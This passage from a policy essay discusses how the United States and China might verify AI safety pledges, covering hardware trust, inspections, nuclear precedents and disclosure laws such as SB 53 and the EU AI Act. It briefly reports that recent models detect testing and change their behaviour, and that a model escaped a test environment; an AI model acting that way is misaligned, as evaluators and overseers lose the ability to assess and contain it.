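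Trust in the hardware is a problem for both sides. A Chinese developer may not want to run its best model on an American chip that signs statements for American inspectors, and the inspectors would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip. Shih and colleagues therefore consider how the two countries could do research on these tools that both would trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already judged verification suitable for cooperation between rivals. Verification has also drawn some interest in China, where the Tsinghua University scholar Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers should not be the only ones to hold the records of what their models did.

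AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objects that governments needn't wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. The Oxford initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. Both can be right, because a large unauthorised training run would involve hundreds of people who have to write to one another, and inspectors could read those messages. Inspection would work for catching big violations, but it looks hopeless as a way to attract a non-reporter, because a company that won't publish its test results is unlikely to let a foreign government read its email.

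Shih and colleagues also use lessons from past cooperation to ask what is possible and where the limits are. Nuclear testing is one discouraging precedent. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks. AI negotiators could likewise agree to verify only what is easy to verify, such as the size of a data centre, and leave out tests of the models inside it.

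A more basic difficulty is that a true statement about a test may not mean much, because recent models can detect that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. A cryptographic proof would then confirm only that the model behaved well when it had detected the test. Rost treats his broader argument about the limits of transparency as a hypothesis, because the most capable systems he studied also had the weakest institutions overseeing them. The problem still affects which claims are worth proving, since some, such as whether a developer tested a model before release or how much computing power it used in training, do not depend on how the model behaves during a test.

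*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of proposed methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical limits do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. A pledge drafted in 2027 could include a pilot of one or two such checks, but it should not rely on them for most of its coverage.

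Outsiders can run some checks without the developer's consent. Leading Chinese developers often release their models' weights, so a foreign laboratory can download a model and test it. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mentions that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Recipients of Chinese aid similarly supplied information about China. But tests of released models reveal nothing about a model before its release or about accidents inside the company.

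### Disclosure that domestic law requires

All four designs above leave incumbents free to disclose less. But if domestic law requires incumbents to report, they must publish the same reports however vague the international text they sign. The emissions law that King and Lenox's study relied on worked this way.

California's SB 53 does this for several of the main incumbents. Besides publishing a framework, a large frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so no outsider has to check what a developer publishes on the seven questions.

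The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Much of what they submit goes only to officials. But the Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer that wants European customers must therefore meet these requirements even if it never signs a pledge, something none of the summit texts achieved.

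In the coverage example, laws like these protect the incumbents' 0.42, because an incumbent can't escape California law as easily as it could move to a lower tier. But any pledge terms that go beyond the legal minimum are still at risk.

If American developers have to publish anyway, conditional pledges become weaker because those developers can't credibly threaten to stay silent until others join. Legislators who require reporting from incumbents therefore give up some bargaining power over outsiders. This is probably a good trade, since that bargaining power was doubtful to begin with.

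A legislature can also repeal a disclosure duty, an agency can decline to enforce it, and Congress could override state laws. The United States stopped filing its climate inventory even though a treaty required one. But a repeal needs a separate, usually public, decision, and negotiators at a summit can't bring it about by replacing "shall" with "may". A pledge can state that nothing in it reduces a member's duties under domestic law. Drafters should be more careful with the familiar phrase "subject to domestic law", which would let a government with weak rules excuse its companies from the pledge.

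The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours this sort of parallel progress between the United States and China, in which each country improves its own safety rules and shares selected information about threats and testing methods with the other. This is easier to negotiate than a common text, but the two governments can each claim progress under rules that nobody can compare.

China could make its own rules more useful to outsiders without negotiating anything. According to The Tribune, it has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, and the CAC already publishes a list of approved services. The CAC could add two columns to that list, one showing whether a model had been tested for weapons-related abilities and the other showing who ran the tests. This would oblige someone to run the tests, and it would not reveal any company's secrets.
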